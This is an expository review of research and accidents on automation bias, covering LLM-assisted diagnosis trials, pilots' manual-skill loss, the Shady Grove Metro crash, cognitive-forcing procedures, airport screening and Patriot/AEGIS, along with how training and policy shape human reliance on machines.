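A 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second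 73.3%. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

Twenty hours of training did not fully protect the doctors in the trial from wrong advice, but the course may still have helped, because untrained doctors might have done worse. No group worked without advice, so part of the 14-point gap may have arisen because doctors lost good advice rather than because they followed bad advice.

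An earlier trial from the same researchers suggests that trained doctors can also rely on AI too little. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 doctors completed the study after training, some with access to a language model and some with only conventional resources. Those with the model scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%, in about the same time per case. But the model alone scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the doctors who could use it, so they must have rejected, overlooked or never asked for some of its useful output.

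The Pakistani trial doesn't show whether the course contributed to the doctors' large improvement, because both groups had taken it. In an American trial without a course, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), access to a language model did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model alone did better than the doctors did. But the two trials also involved different doctors and settings, so the course may not explain the different results. To isolate the course's effect, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to take it or not, then test both groups with right and wrong advice.

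Short lectures look even less promising. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard an introductory lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then worked with a chatbot. They still did not reliably distinguish the chatbot's helpful influence from its harmful influence.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested whether cues about the reliability of AI advice help doctors who have already been trained to use AI. In the trial, 72 of these doctors assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, which again contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic-light colour showing how reliable its advice was likely to be. The rating was the average of ratings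 from three language models of different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

Unlike the word "Verify" in Skitka's experiment, the traffic light changed from case to case, so it showed doctors where to direct their effort. But the trial tested the light together with the overall accuracy figure, so it can't show which of the two helped. The light may also work less well in ordinary use. Other models had a good chance of detecting errors that researchers had inserted into ChatGPT's advice, but they may share the mistakes that ChatGPT makes on its own, in which case a wrong answer would get a green light.

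### Practising better habits

The training described so far is mostly meant to change what people know. Another approach is to have them practise the behaviour itself. In *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025) had participants make decisions about ships based on the ships' movements, with help from a machine-learning aid. At first, participants had to collect a lot of evidence and use the aid often. Afterwards, they could choose how much evidence to collect and how often to use the aid.

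Once free to choose, participants collected less evidence and used the aid less than the training had required, but they still did better than in trials without the aid. Such training could correct under-reliance in people who avoid an aid because they have never seen how much it helps. The evidence for this is limited, because the improvement may have come simply from having the aid. A comparison with people who could choose freely from the start would show what the training added.

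In 2000, Metzger and colleagues tried using variable-priority training to improve attention. Trainees do several tasks at once while an instructor changes which task they should favour, so they practise moving their attention between tasks. This method suits the problem of competing tasks better than ordinary practice does, but there is too little evidence to say how well it reduces complacency.

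### Which training suits which error

The table matches each kind of training to the error it is best suited to correct. An organisation can use its test results and interviews to find the relevant row.

| Training | Error it addresses | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| More practice with normally working automation | Lack of operating skill | No reduction in complacency |
| Briefing on omission and commission errors | Commission errors | Fewer among students; no benefit found in airline crews |
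| Planted failures | Omission or commission errors, depending on the failures planted | Fewer errors of the kind practised |
| Feedback on the person's and the aid's records | Appraisal errors in either direction | Rejection of a better aid fell from 84% to 55% |
| Scenario training added to that feedback | Intent errors that lead to under-reliance | Rejection fell further, to 29% |
| Correct answer after each case | Misjudging how reliable an adviser is | Large effect when advisers were always right or always wrong |
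| Rules about where an AI system fails | Relying on it in the wrong cases | Helped with images; no effect on academic questions |
| Required use of an aid at first | Under-reliance from unfamiliarity | Better than unaided work, but no isolated test |
| Practice in dividing attention | Omission errors when tasks compete | Too little evidence |
| AI literacy course | Not knowing what an AI system can and cannot do | No trial has isolated its effect |

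Staff who are new to a machine may need several of these, and the order could matter. In *Training People to Use Automation*, written for the US Army Research Institute, Barnett proposes starting with tasks where the automation saves obvious effort, so that trainees see a reason to use it. He describes an officer who avoided a digital command system and relied on paper maps until his unit drove beyond the area they covered. The digital system did cover the new area, and the experience persuaded him to use it. In Barnett's plan, trainees then learn the system's other functions, and only after that experience its failures. Refresher training maintains the skills they seldom use.

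Barnett bases the plan on earlier research but does not test it. His advice to avoid failures at first does not fit well with the AutoCAMS experiment, in which one wrong diagnosis at the start of a session made students more careful for the rest of it. Those students had already learned to find faults by hand and to use the aid, so they had more training than Barnett's beginners. Avoiding failures at first makes most sense for staff who are reluctant to use a machine. If an organisation's own test shows that new staff accept nearly all of the machine's output, the organisation has little reason to spend the first sessions building their confidence in it.

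## How can people stay able to take over when automation fails?

The training described so far mainly helps people notice that a machine is wrong. An operator who takes over must also work out what has failed, choose a response and carry it out, often in a hurry.

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) found that people can manage the first step and still fail at the others. Sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator in which the researchers had secretly disabled the warnings of instrument faults. The researchers made one altimeter lag, skewed one heading indicator, and blocked the sensors behind every airspeed reading. The table shows how many pilots took each step.

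| | Altimeter | Heading indicator | Airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Compared other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Diagnosed the fault | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| Left the assigned altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | 12 | 6 | 15 |

Nearly every pilot noticed each fault, but many still acted on the false reading. Twelve strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, including all five who had not looked at another altimeter. With the false airspeed, half the pilots set off the stall warning at most twice, while the rest set it off four to 13 times. A normal crew would probably have done better, because the copilot in the experiment was told not to point out problems or suggest solutions.

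Air France Flight 447 also had faulty airspeed readings before it crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The automatic system handed control to the crew, and the aircraft stalled. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* quotes the accident report, which lists the "absence of any training, at high altitude, in manual aeroplane handling" among the contributing causes.

### How automation wears away its own backup

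The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Designers automate a job partly because they consider people unreliable, but they leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Watching gives that person little practice at the job, so their skill declines while the machine works. When it fails, they usually need more skill than routine operation requires.

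Bainbridge added that the first operators of an automated plant have often run it by hand, but their successors will never have done so. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

Lost skill can also increase over-reliance, which then erodes skill further. *Flight Crew Reliance on Automation* (Wood, 2004), written for the UK Civil Aviation Authority, describes the authority's concern that pilots who are out of practice become less inclined to disconnect the autopilot, and so get even less practice. *Flight rules for clinical AI* describes a similar cycle in which declining skills create a need for more automation.

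Suppose an operator is right in 85% of cases by hand and her aid is right in 80%, with nothing to indicate which cases either will get wrong. If she always follows the aid, she over-relies on it. After two years without practice, her own accuracy has fallen to 75%. Following the aid is now the better choice, so a test of her reliance would show no problem, even though she is ten percentage points less accurate than she used to be when the aid breaks down. The organisation can detect this loss only if it measured her unaided accuracy before the decline. She may not have noticed the decline either, and could switch the aid off when she should use it.

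The evidence for the full cycle is weaker than the argument for it. Wood found very little published research on pilots' loss of manual skill, and most of it relied on questionnaires and interviews. Pilots consistently reported a decline, but their reports could not show how large it was or which skills it affected.

### Which skills fade

In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots in instrument flying, then tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of position and recognising abnormal situations.

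Airline pilots today fly often but leave much of the work to computers, so Casner and colleagues tested whether the same division holds for them. The 16 pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying. Eleven said they at least sometimes practised with the autopilot off but still followed a flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make. Only two also practised without the flight director. None practised navigating by radio beacon without the flight management computer, which stores the route and tracks the aircraft along it.

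The pilots' handling skills had held up fairly well. Flying the arrival by hand without a flight director, they left their assigned course on one of 48 occasions and their assigned altitude on five, compared with no course deviations and one altitude deviation on autopilot. Their navigation was much worse without the flight management computer. Only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and aborted landing without a significant error. Four failed to begin a descent that they had just read aloud from the chart, and three went below the minimum altitude for the approach. They lost track of where they were and what came next, but they had not forgotten how to work the equipment, since nearly all of them could still tune the beacons.

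The researchers had no earlier scores for these pilots, so they could not measure how far each skill had fallen. Some pilots may never have been good at the tasks they failed. But the pattern matches the 1971 results, and all 16 pilots said they had practised beacon navigation a lot in their early training.

Attention may matter as well as practice. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (r = .56). With only 16 pilots, the 95% confidence interval runs from about .09 to .83, so the link could be anywhere from slight to very strong. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who actively follow what the computer is doing may keep their skills. If so, better monitoring would protect against skill loss as well as missed failures. But the researchers doubt whether people can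 keep paying attention to a system that seldom fails.

### Rehearsed emergencies and unexpected ones

Seven of the 16 pilots said that their airline's recurrent training at least sometimes included practice with puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the three faults no better than the other nine. This may be because airlines rehearse the same few failures in the same way. NASA's slide set *Human Factors of Automation in the Airline Cockpit* describes airlines as practising a single example of each abnormal event.

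*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes an experiment that Casner, Geven and Kent Williams published in 2013. Eighteen active 747 pilots first faced emergencies in a simulator as they had practised them in training, and all responded correctly. When the same emergencies came in unfamiliar circumstances, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors. They had just shown that they knew the right responses, so they must have had trouble recognising the emergency, or recalling and applying the response when surprised.

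Rehearsing one version of an emergency can teach the wrong response. When Colgan Air Flight 3407 neared a stall at Buffalo in February 2009, the captain pulled the nose up instead of lowering it, and the aircraft crashed. Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck* points out that this fitted his training, which had taught him to hold his altitude.

A Dutch simulator experiment tested whether varied practice works better. Twenty airline pilots spent about half an hour practising engine and rudder failures in a largely unfamiliar light twin-engined aircraft. Half knew beforehand what would fail and how to respond, and repeated each exercise several times before moving on. The other half knew only that something would go wrong. The researchers mixed the types of failure for this group, varied the timing, wind and side affected, and explained each failure only after the first attempt.

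The varied group generally took longer to identify failures during practice, so an instructor judging the training by practice performance might have preferred the predictable version. The test then combined the failures in a new way. One engine slowly lost power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots in the varied group landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten in the predictable group. Of the other eight in the predictable group, four lost control in the air.

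The benefit did not clearly extend beyond the principle the pilots had practised. In a test with a false airspeed reading, the two groups did about equally well. The varied group had apparently learned how uneven thrust affects an aircraft rather than how to cope with surprises in general, though with only ten pilots in each group, the test could easily have missed a modest general benefit. This resembles the finding that planted failures improve checking mainly for the kinds of failure people have already encountered. Both tests came straight after the practice, so they did not measure how long the advantage lasts.

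### What a recurrent training session should contain

Nobody has tested a complete session built on these findings, but they suggest what one could include. The pilot should fly an approach by hand without the flight director. This part can be brief because handling skills fade slowly. More of the session should go to navigation and diagnosis. In one exercise, the pilot could state the aircraft's position and the next step at each point on the route. In another, she could compare independent instruments to find a false reading.

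Emergencies in training should come unannounced and in mixed order, each in several versions, with some uneventful flights between them so that pilots do not come to expect a failure every time. After the first attempt, the instructor explains the principle and then changes the circumstances again. Some exercises should run at full speed without pauses. A stall-training experiment by the Dutch research institute TNO (2022) suggested that self-paced practice may leave pilots poorly prepared for surprises in flight, where they cannot set the pace, but the evidence was mostly trends that were not statistically significant.

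Pilots also need practice in deciding how much automation to give up. Wood mentions crews that disconnected the autopilot after flying too fast in turbulence, then strayed from their assigned altitude. They could probably have left it on if they had understood it better. Flying with partial automation has its own difficulties. During aborted landings in the 2014 experiment, pilots who flew by hand but kept the flight director and automatic throttle on missed their assigned speed on 12 of 32 occasions, compared with two when they controlled everything themselves.

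The session should end with a version of an emergency that the pilot has not practised. The instructor can score separately whether she noticed the problem, compared other sources, diagnosed the cause and responded correctly, because a single pass mark would not show which of these she needs to practise.

### What regulators ask of pilots

According to Wood, pilots in Britain in 2004 had to demonstrate their manual flying skills only once a year, in an instrument approach with one engine out, an aborted landing and a landing. Pilots could prepare for those specific manoeuvres, so passing was weak evidence that they could take over when they didn't expect to.

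After the Colgan accident, the NTSB called for training in full, unexpected stalls in which the autopilot disengages, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) changed its rules in 2013. Section 121.423 of its regulations now requires airline pilots to practise full stalls, recovery from upsets and bounced landings, slow flight by hand, manual departures and arrivals on instruments, and flying by hand without reliable airspeed readings. A working paper on automation dependency, submitted to the United Nations aviation agency ICAO, describes the American aim as making pilots proficient in both manual flight and automation, whatever their earlier experience. European rules also require training in preventing and recovering from upsets.

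The American list of manoeuvres would have covered the main handling problems on the Air France and Colgan flights. It puts less emphasis on navigating without a computer, where Casner and colleagues found some of the most frequent errors. An airline can also comply by practising just one version of each manoeuvre, and predictable drills of this kind failed in the 2013 experiment.

Official advice and airline policy, more than rules on simulator training, determine how much pilots should fly by hand on ordinary flights. The FAA has issued several alerts and circulars urging airlines to maintain pilots' manual skills, as *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* notes, and the airlines' trade association, IATA, recommends regular practice. Airlines can still discourage manual flying. In July 2013, an Asiana Boeing 777 struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco after its crew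 unintentionally turned off the automatic speed control during a visual approach and did not monitor the airspeed properly. The NTSB listed the flying pilot's inadequate training in visual approaches as a contributing factor, according to Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*. It also criticised the airline for giving its pilots too little opportunity to fly by hand.

### Practice in flight or in a simulator

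The main advantage of practising on ordinary flights is its low cost. A pilot who flies by hand for five minutes on each of 100 flights a year gets more than eight hours of practice during scheduled work. To give her the same practice in a simulator, the airline would have to pay for the machine, an instructor and her time away from scheduled flights. Long-haul pilots benefit less from practice in flight because they make far fewer take-offs and landings.

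Passengers bear the risk of hand-flying practice. Altitude errors in the 2014 experiment occurred five times in 48 by hand and once in 48 on autopilot. These are too few to give a reliable estimate, but they show what can go wrong. Hand-flying also gives the other pilot more to monitor. An airline can limit the danger by allowing practice only in good weather and light traffic, with a rested crew and the autopilot ready to re-engage.

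*Leans Illusion in Hexapod Simulator Facilitates Erroneous Responses to Artificial Horizon* cites an analysis in which more than 60% of investigated accidents involved manual handling errors, often around a change from automatic to manual control. Because this figure is drawn only from accidents, it does not by itself show that pilots need more manual flying practice or that hand-flying is dangerous.

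Some skills are too dangerous to practise with passengers aboard, such as handling a stall or false airspeed readings. Pilots also get almost no manual practice at cruising height, where aircraft fly close together vertically and normally have to hold their altitude automatically. These exercises belong in a simulator. However, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, simulators that do not meet the FAA's standards for modelling full stalls may teach only the approach to a stall, and a shortage of manufacturers' data has made the models hard to improve.

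Airlines can therefore have pilots maintain their handling skills on suitable flights and practise for surprises and dangerous manoeuvres in full simulators. Casner and colleagues also point to good evidence that computer-based simulators, which can be much cheaper, help maintain skills such as navigation and diagnosis. Pilots could use these to practise the skills that fade fastest more often than they could visit a full simulator.

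### Skill loss among people who use AI

Doctors may lose unaided skill in a similar way. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined four Polish centres where 19 experienced endoscopists had begun using AI to find adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

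The study was observational and had no comparison group of endoscopists who never received AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, which could have left the endoscopists more hurried or tired, and the patients may have differed. Even with AI, the endoscopists found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. Since AI usually raises detection, this suggests patients or working conditions explain at least part of the fall.

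Detection rates may have fallen over the three months because the endoscopists had got used to waiting for the software to mark adenomas, rather than because they had lost the ability to recognise them. That habit might disappear after a few days without AI, whereas lost skill would take longer to rebuild. A hospital could distinguish the two by tracking detection rates for several weeks after withdrawing the software.

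Randomised experiments give firmer evidence about people who are still learning. In a study of nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some of them an AI chatbot for mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher during practice than students without one, but 17% lower in a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. In a 2026 experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those with AI help were not significantly faster at the work, and they averaged 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it. People in both experiments failed to learn a new skill rather than losing one they already had, so the results are closer to Bainbridge's worry about the operators who come after the first generation.

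*AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* recommends that surgeons deliberately maintain their ability to work without AI and that hospitals assess it periodically, as airlines do with manual flying. Hospitals also face a similar choice to airlines between live practice and simulation. An endoscopist who works without AI one day a week gets realistic practice, but her patients that day may lose the benefit of the software. Practicing on recorded examinations puts no patient at risk, but it only trains her to recognize adenomas, not to handle the instrument.

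How much skill people should maintain depends on what they will need it for. A flight crew has to keep flying when its automation fails, but a hospital can usually postpone a routine colonoscopy if its detection software breaks down. Endoscopists need their unaided skill mainly to find what the software misses. Before introducing the software, a hospital should measure its doctors' unaided detection rates over enough months to show their normal variation.

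## Which policies and procedures improve reliance?

A rule can make even well-trained operators rely on automation badly. On 6 January 1996, during a snowstorm, an automatically driven Washington Metro train ran through Shady Grove station, the end of its line. It hit an empty train standing about 470 feet beyond the platform, killing the moving train's operator. Seven weeks earlier, managers had forbidden controllers to let operators drive by hand except in an emergency.

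### A rule that took away the choice

For about 20 years before the ban, operators had driven by hand in bad weather, entering stations at no more than 25 mph. They had also driven by hand once a week to stay in practice, and on the first trip of each morning. Managers ended all three practices in November 1995 because many trains had developed flat spots on their wheels, which some evidence linked to manual driving. Engineers began planning tests to find the cause, but managers did not wait for the results, according to the NTSB's *Collision of Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Train T-111 with Standing Train* (1996).

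On the night of the accident, trains began sliding past platforms soon after 10 p.m. One controller told investigators that he had asked several times to switch trains to manual and that his superintendent had refused each time. The superintendent did not recall the requests but said he would have refused them. The train that later crashed overran one station by all four cars and the next by one. Because its front car had stopped beyond the platform, the train did not receive its reduced speed setting and defaulted to the highest available, 75 mph. The operator reported this, and a second controller told him to stay in automatic. That controller later said he had not felt the situation was an emergency in which he could overrule the system and "put my job on the line".

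Both controllers had been worried that night, so they did not necessarily trust the automation too much. Managers had made the choice for them, which is what Parasuraman and Riley called abuse. The train-control system allowed enough stopping distance for trains that could slow by at least 1.65 mph per second, but the specification for these cars guaranteed only 0.88 on very slippery rails. Manual driving in bad weather had hidden the mismatch for years. Managers did not discover it because they bypassed their own procedure for rule changes, which would have involved the safety office.

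Managers also failed to check whether the ban was working. The system recorded 14 station overruns in the 17 days before the ban took effect, nine on the first day after it took effect and 85 in December. Wheel flats, which the ban was supposed to reduce, rose from 82 in the six weeks before it to 92 in the six weeks after. The NTSB acknowledged that other factors may have influenced both counts, but the increases gave managers good reason to reconsider the ban within weeks.

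The accident does not show that operators should always decide for themselves. The NTSB accepted that people, rather than the automation, had caused most of the Metro's earlier accidents. The ban was also only one of several causes. Managers had told staff not to leave standby trains on the arrival track, but only orally, and staff often ignored the instruction.

The Metro suspended automatic driving after a fatal collision in 2009 and had restored it on all lines by June 2025 (Vantuono, 2025, *WMATA Restores ATO to All Lines*). Automatic driving is again the standard, but the *Rail Operations and Safety Update* from WMATA, which runs the Metro, lists slippery rails and severe weather among the conditions in which operators may drive by hand. Overruns increased again after the restart, and this time managers responded with countermeasures. Inspectors then visited a training class unannounced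 to check that the countermeasures were in place, according to *ATO Training Inspection* (2025) from WMSC, the Metro's safety regulator.

A strict rule to follow the automation can still be right, as with the rule that the Überlingen investigators wanted for collision-avoidance equipment. Pilots have only seconds to respond to this equipment, and it coordinates the movements of both aircraft, so a crew that departs from its instructions can undo the other crew's correct response. At Shady Grove, by contrast, the controllers had been hearing about overruns for at least 20 minutes and knew that the rails were slippery, which the automation did not take into account. A rule to follow automation therefore suits decisions in which operators have little time and no better information. Where they may have better information, the rule should specify the conditions in which it lapses and who on each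 shift can suspend it.

### Judging before seeing the advice

An organisation can require people to record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This should reduce commission errors, because someone who has already looked at the evidence is less likely to accept wrong advice without thinking. The soldier-detection experiments gave only indirect evidence for this, but later studies have directly tested the order of judgement and advice.

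In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. They took no longer, and they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

A procedure that makes people reject more advice of both kinds will reduce over-reliance and increase under-reliance. Suppose a hospital's software is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. Having doctors answer first cuts the share of wrong advice they accept from 40% to 25%, which prevents 15 errors. If it also raises the share of right advice they reject from 3% to 5%, it causes 18 new ones. When all errors are equally serious, the procedure helps only if:

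Fall in wrong advice accepted × share of advice that is wrong > rise in right advice rejected × share of advice that is right

With software that is right 90% of the time, the procedure reduces total errors only if it lowers the rate of accepting wrong answers by more than nine times as much as it raises the rate of rejecting right ones. It is therefore most useful when the software is mediocre, or when accepting a wrong answer is much more serious than rejecting a right one.

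When an aid is very accurate, it may matter little whether people see its opinion before or after giving their own. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Selin Everett and colleagues report a trial in which 70 clinicians diagnosed written cases. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85%, those who gave their own first averaged 82%, and those with only conventional resources averaged 75%. The difference between the first two groups was not statistically significant. The AI also summarized where it and the clinician disagreed, which may have reduced the effect of the order.

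An organisation that has staff answer before they see the machine's answer should also tell them what to do when the two differ. It could send those cases to a colleague who has seen neither answer, which would counteract the drop in requests for second opinions. If the machine is a chatbot, staff should record their answer where the chatbot cannot read it, or it may just agree with them.

### Required checks and pauses

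Answering before seeing the AI's suggestion is one of several procedures, called cognitive forcing, that interrupt a quick decision to make people think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three of them in an experiment with 199 people, who chose ingredient substitutions to make meals healthier. Some participants had to answer first, some had to wait for the suggestion, and some saw it only if they asked. These participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who simply received a suggestion with an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and the designs gave more help to people who enjoy demanding thought. Staff may therefore look for ways around such a procedure, and those who most need it may benefit less than their colleagues.

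*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) measured both over-reliance and under-reliance. In the experiment, 400 people answered logic questions or estimated quantities in pictures, then answered again after advice from a language model. The researchers added a warning to the advice, highlighted its uncertain parts, or gave the reasoning without the final answer, so that people had to work it out. These changes reduced over-reliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance, so an organisation that tracked only how often its staff accepted wrong advice would have judged them successful.

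The trial that gave doctors a traffic light for AI advice suggests that checks may work better when concentrated on doubtful cases. A hospital could require a full check whenever the light is red or amber. Doctors might then examine green cases less carefully, so the hospital should also require a full check on a random sample of green cases.

A required check also has to use an independent source, which the hourly position plots on the Royal Majesty did not. And it has to make people take in what they see, which some students in the AutoCAMS experiments failed to do. A form with spaces for the actual and expected nitrogen flow is harder to complete without thinking than a box marked "checked".

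Some organisations withdraw the automation from users who don't pay attention. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes Tesla's recall of two million cars in December 2023. US regulators had found at least 13 fatal crashes to which foreseeable misuse of Tesla's driver-assistance software apparently contributed. Tesla's update made the alerts more prominent and suspended automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. A suspension is harder to ignore than an alert, but its effect is unclear, and regulators opened an investigation into the update in April 2024.

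### Checklists

Checklists mainly prevent people from forgetting steps. An electronic checklist can also track skipped items, but it may encourage pilots to look at the list instead of the aircraft.

Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, gave pilots in a simulator conflicting signs of an engine fire. The electronic checklist, which sensed the aircraft's state, indicated that they should shut down one engine, but the instruments showed that the other was more badly damaged. Of the pilots using the electronic checklist, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those using a paper one. Pilots with the electronic checklist also discussed less information before deciding.

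Going back to paper would not necessarily solve the problem. Pilots in the experiment also showed signs of gathering less information when they carried out the steps from memory. Both methods let pilots complete a step without checking the engine instruments. An electronic checklist could still track the steps if pilots had to read out values from those instruments before any action they could not easily reverse. The experiment did not test that design, so an airline would have to try it in a simulator with conflicting indications.

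### Accountability

People may check automation more carefully if they expect to have to justify their decisions, but the effect depends on what they are accountable for. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 181 people perform a simulated flight task with an imperfect aid. Participants who were accountable for their accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for speed did not reduce errors. A hospital that asks doctors to check its software carefully but judges them on how many X-rays they read is therefore rewarding speed rather than accuracy.

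Making people accountable may help less when they are professionals. In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, telling airline pilots that they would be accountable made no clear difference. But pilots who said they already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. They may have been more careful in general, so the result does not show that an employer could produce the same feeling in others.

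The way an organisation assigns blame can push staff towards over-reliance or under-reliance. If it investigates only cases in which a doctor followed the software's wrong advice, her safest course is to override the software whenever she has doubts. If it investigates only overrides that turned out badly, she is safer agreeing with the software. Reviewers can avoid this by sampling both accepted and rejected advice, and judging each decision on what the doctor could have known at the time.

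It is also unfair and sometimes disastrous to hold people responsible for a machine's output without giving them a proper way to dispute it. Kahn and colleagues cite the British Post Office, whose faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who ran its local branches. Officials were more willing to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters had stolen money than that the system was wrong.

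### When an alarm needs a fixed response

Procedures sometimes make people do worse by asking them to decide whether an alarm is right. Airports use detectors that mark possible explosives on X-ray images. In some countries, the screener then checks the image and sends the bag for a second search only if she thinks it may contain something prohibited.

Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested this procedure with professional screeners and analysed the results of 99 of them. Each screener searched 534 images for bombs, guns and knives, with up to 15 seconds per image. The simulated detector marked 48 of the 64 bombs and gave 32 wrong alarms. For one group, all the wrong alarms were on harmless bags. For a second, they were all miscues, meaning that the bag contained a gun or knife but the alarm marked a different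 part of the image. A third group had an equal mix.

The miss rate for knives was about 8 percentage points higher in the two groups with miscues. Screeners in these groups usually recognised that the alarm was wrong, and they were no worse at detecting bombs. They may have examined the marked area, correctly decided that it contained no explosive, and stopped searching too soon. If so, a screener can reject the machine's wrong advice and still make a mistake because of it, and training screeners only to recognise false alarms would not address that mistake.

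The researchers recommend sending every bag with an alarm to a second search, while screeners continue to inspect all images for weapons and bombs. This means more unnecessary searches, with staff searching 70 of every 1,000 harmless bags at the experiment's 7% false alarm rate. The researchers think this is manageable with newer detectors, which could soon bring the rate below 5%.

The experiment did not test the recommended rule. A second search can include opening the bag or testing it chemically for traces of explosives. If staff did only the chemical test, they could resolve the alarm correctly and still hand back a bag containing the knife. The rule therefore has to require a search for every prohibited item, whatever triggered the alarm.

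A fixed response makes sense here because obeying a false alarm takes only a few minutes, and a more thorough check follows. The problem may also be worse at real airports than in the experiment, where 24% of the bags contained a prohibited item, because screeners tend to miss more of these items when they are rare.

### Patriot and AEGIS

Policy can also determine how much of a decision people leave to a machine. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's AEGIS both track aircraft and missiles, and have similar modes. Operators can identify targets themselves, decide when to fire at targets the system identifies, or let the system fire unless somebody stops it.

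According to Kahn and colleagues, the Army and the Navy used these options very differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic firing the default for Patriot, because crews have very little time to respond to a ballistic missile. Critics said that Army training relied on rote drills. The Navy had several qualified sailors help identify each aircraft, and its training material warned that the equipment could fail.

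CSET attributes Patriot's errors in the 2003 Iraq War to over-reliance, because the Army's policy was biased towards the machine. Those errors included the shootings of the British Tornado and the American F/A-18. In some of that year's incidents, the system needed an operator's approval to fire, and the operator approved a wrong identification. The Navy's policy was biased towards people, and CSET classes its 1988 disaster as under-reliance. The AEGIS cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The crew had reported a military aircraft descending, although AEGIS correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing.

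This account is more convincing for the Army than for the Navy. The Navy training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, three years after the airliner was shot down, so it cannot show what the Vincennes crew had learned. The crew was also fighting Iranian vessels during the incident and had received warnings of an attack. They may have misread the display under stress rather than distrusted it.

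The manual also shows that distrust of a machine does not always make people more cautious. It warned that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might be faulty, but said that if time was short and no correct reply came, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". This default protected the ship but endangered any friendly or civilian aircraft that failed to reply. A rule that encourages people to doubt a machine must also state what to do when they cannot resolve the doubt.

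*Machine Failing*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, traces both disasters back to the way the military buys software. Officials usually set the requirements, contractors design and build the system, and operators try it only near the end. By then it is expensive to change a confusing display or fix a known fault. The article quotes an Army psychologist who recalled an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army had already spent the money, so it gave soldiers the system anyway.

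The article's clearest example is a 1991 missile strike on a US barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, which killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot air-defence system failed to intercept the missile because its computer lost precision when it ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they did not treat it as urgent because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long. The article argues that a better organisational culture in the Army could not have prevented the failure. But a rule to restart the computer at set intervals until the correction arrived might have, if the specialists had told crews about the fault.

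Software and policy probably both contributed to the 2003 shootings. In a 2005 review, the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, faulted Patriot's displays and software as well as its operating philosophy and protocols. Poor software can explain why the system misidentified aircraft and why crews found the error hard to see, but not why the Army and Navy used similar modes so differently. Policy determined how likely a misidentification was to lead to a missile launch.

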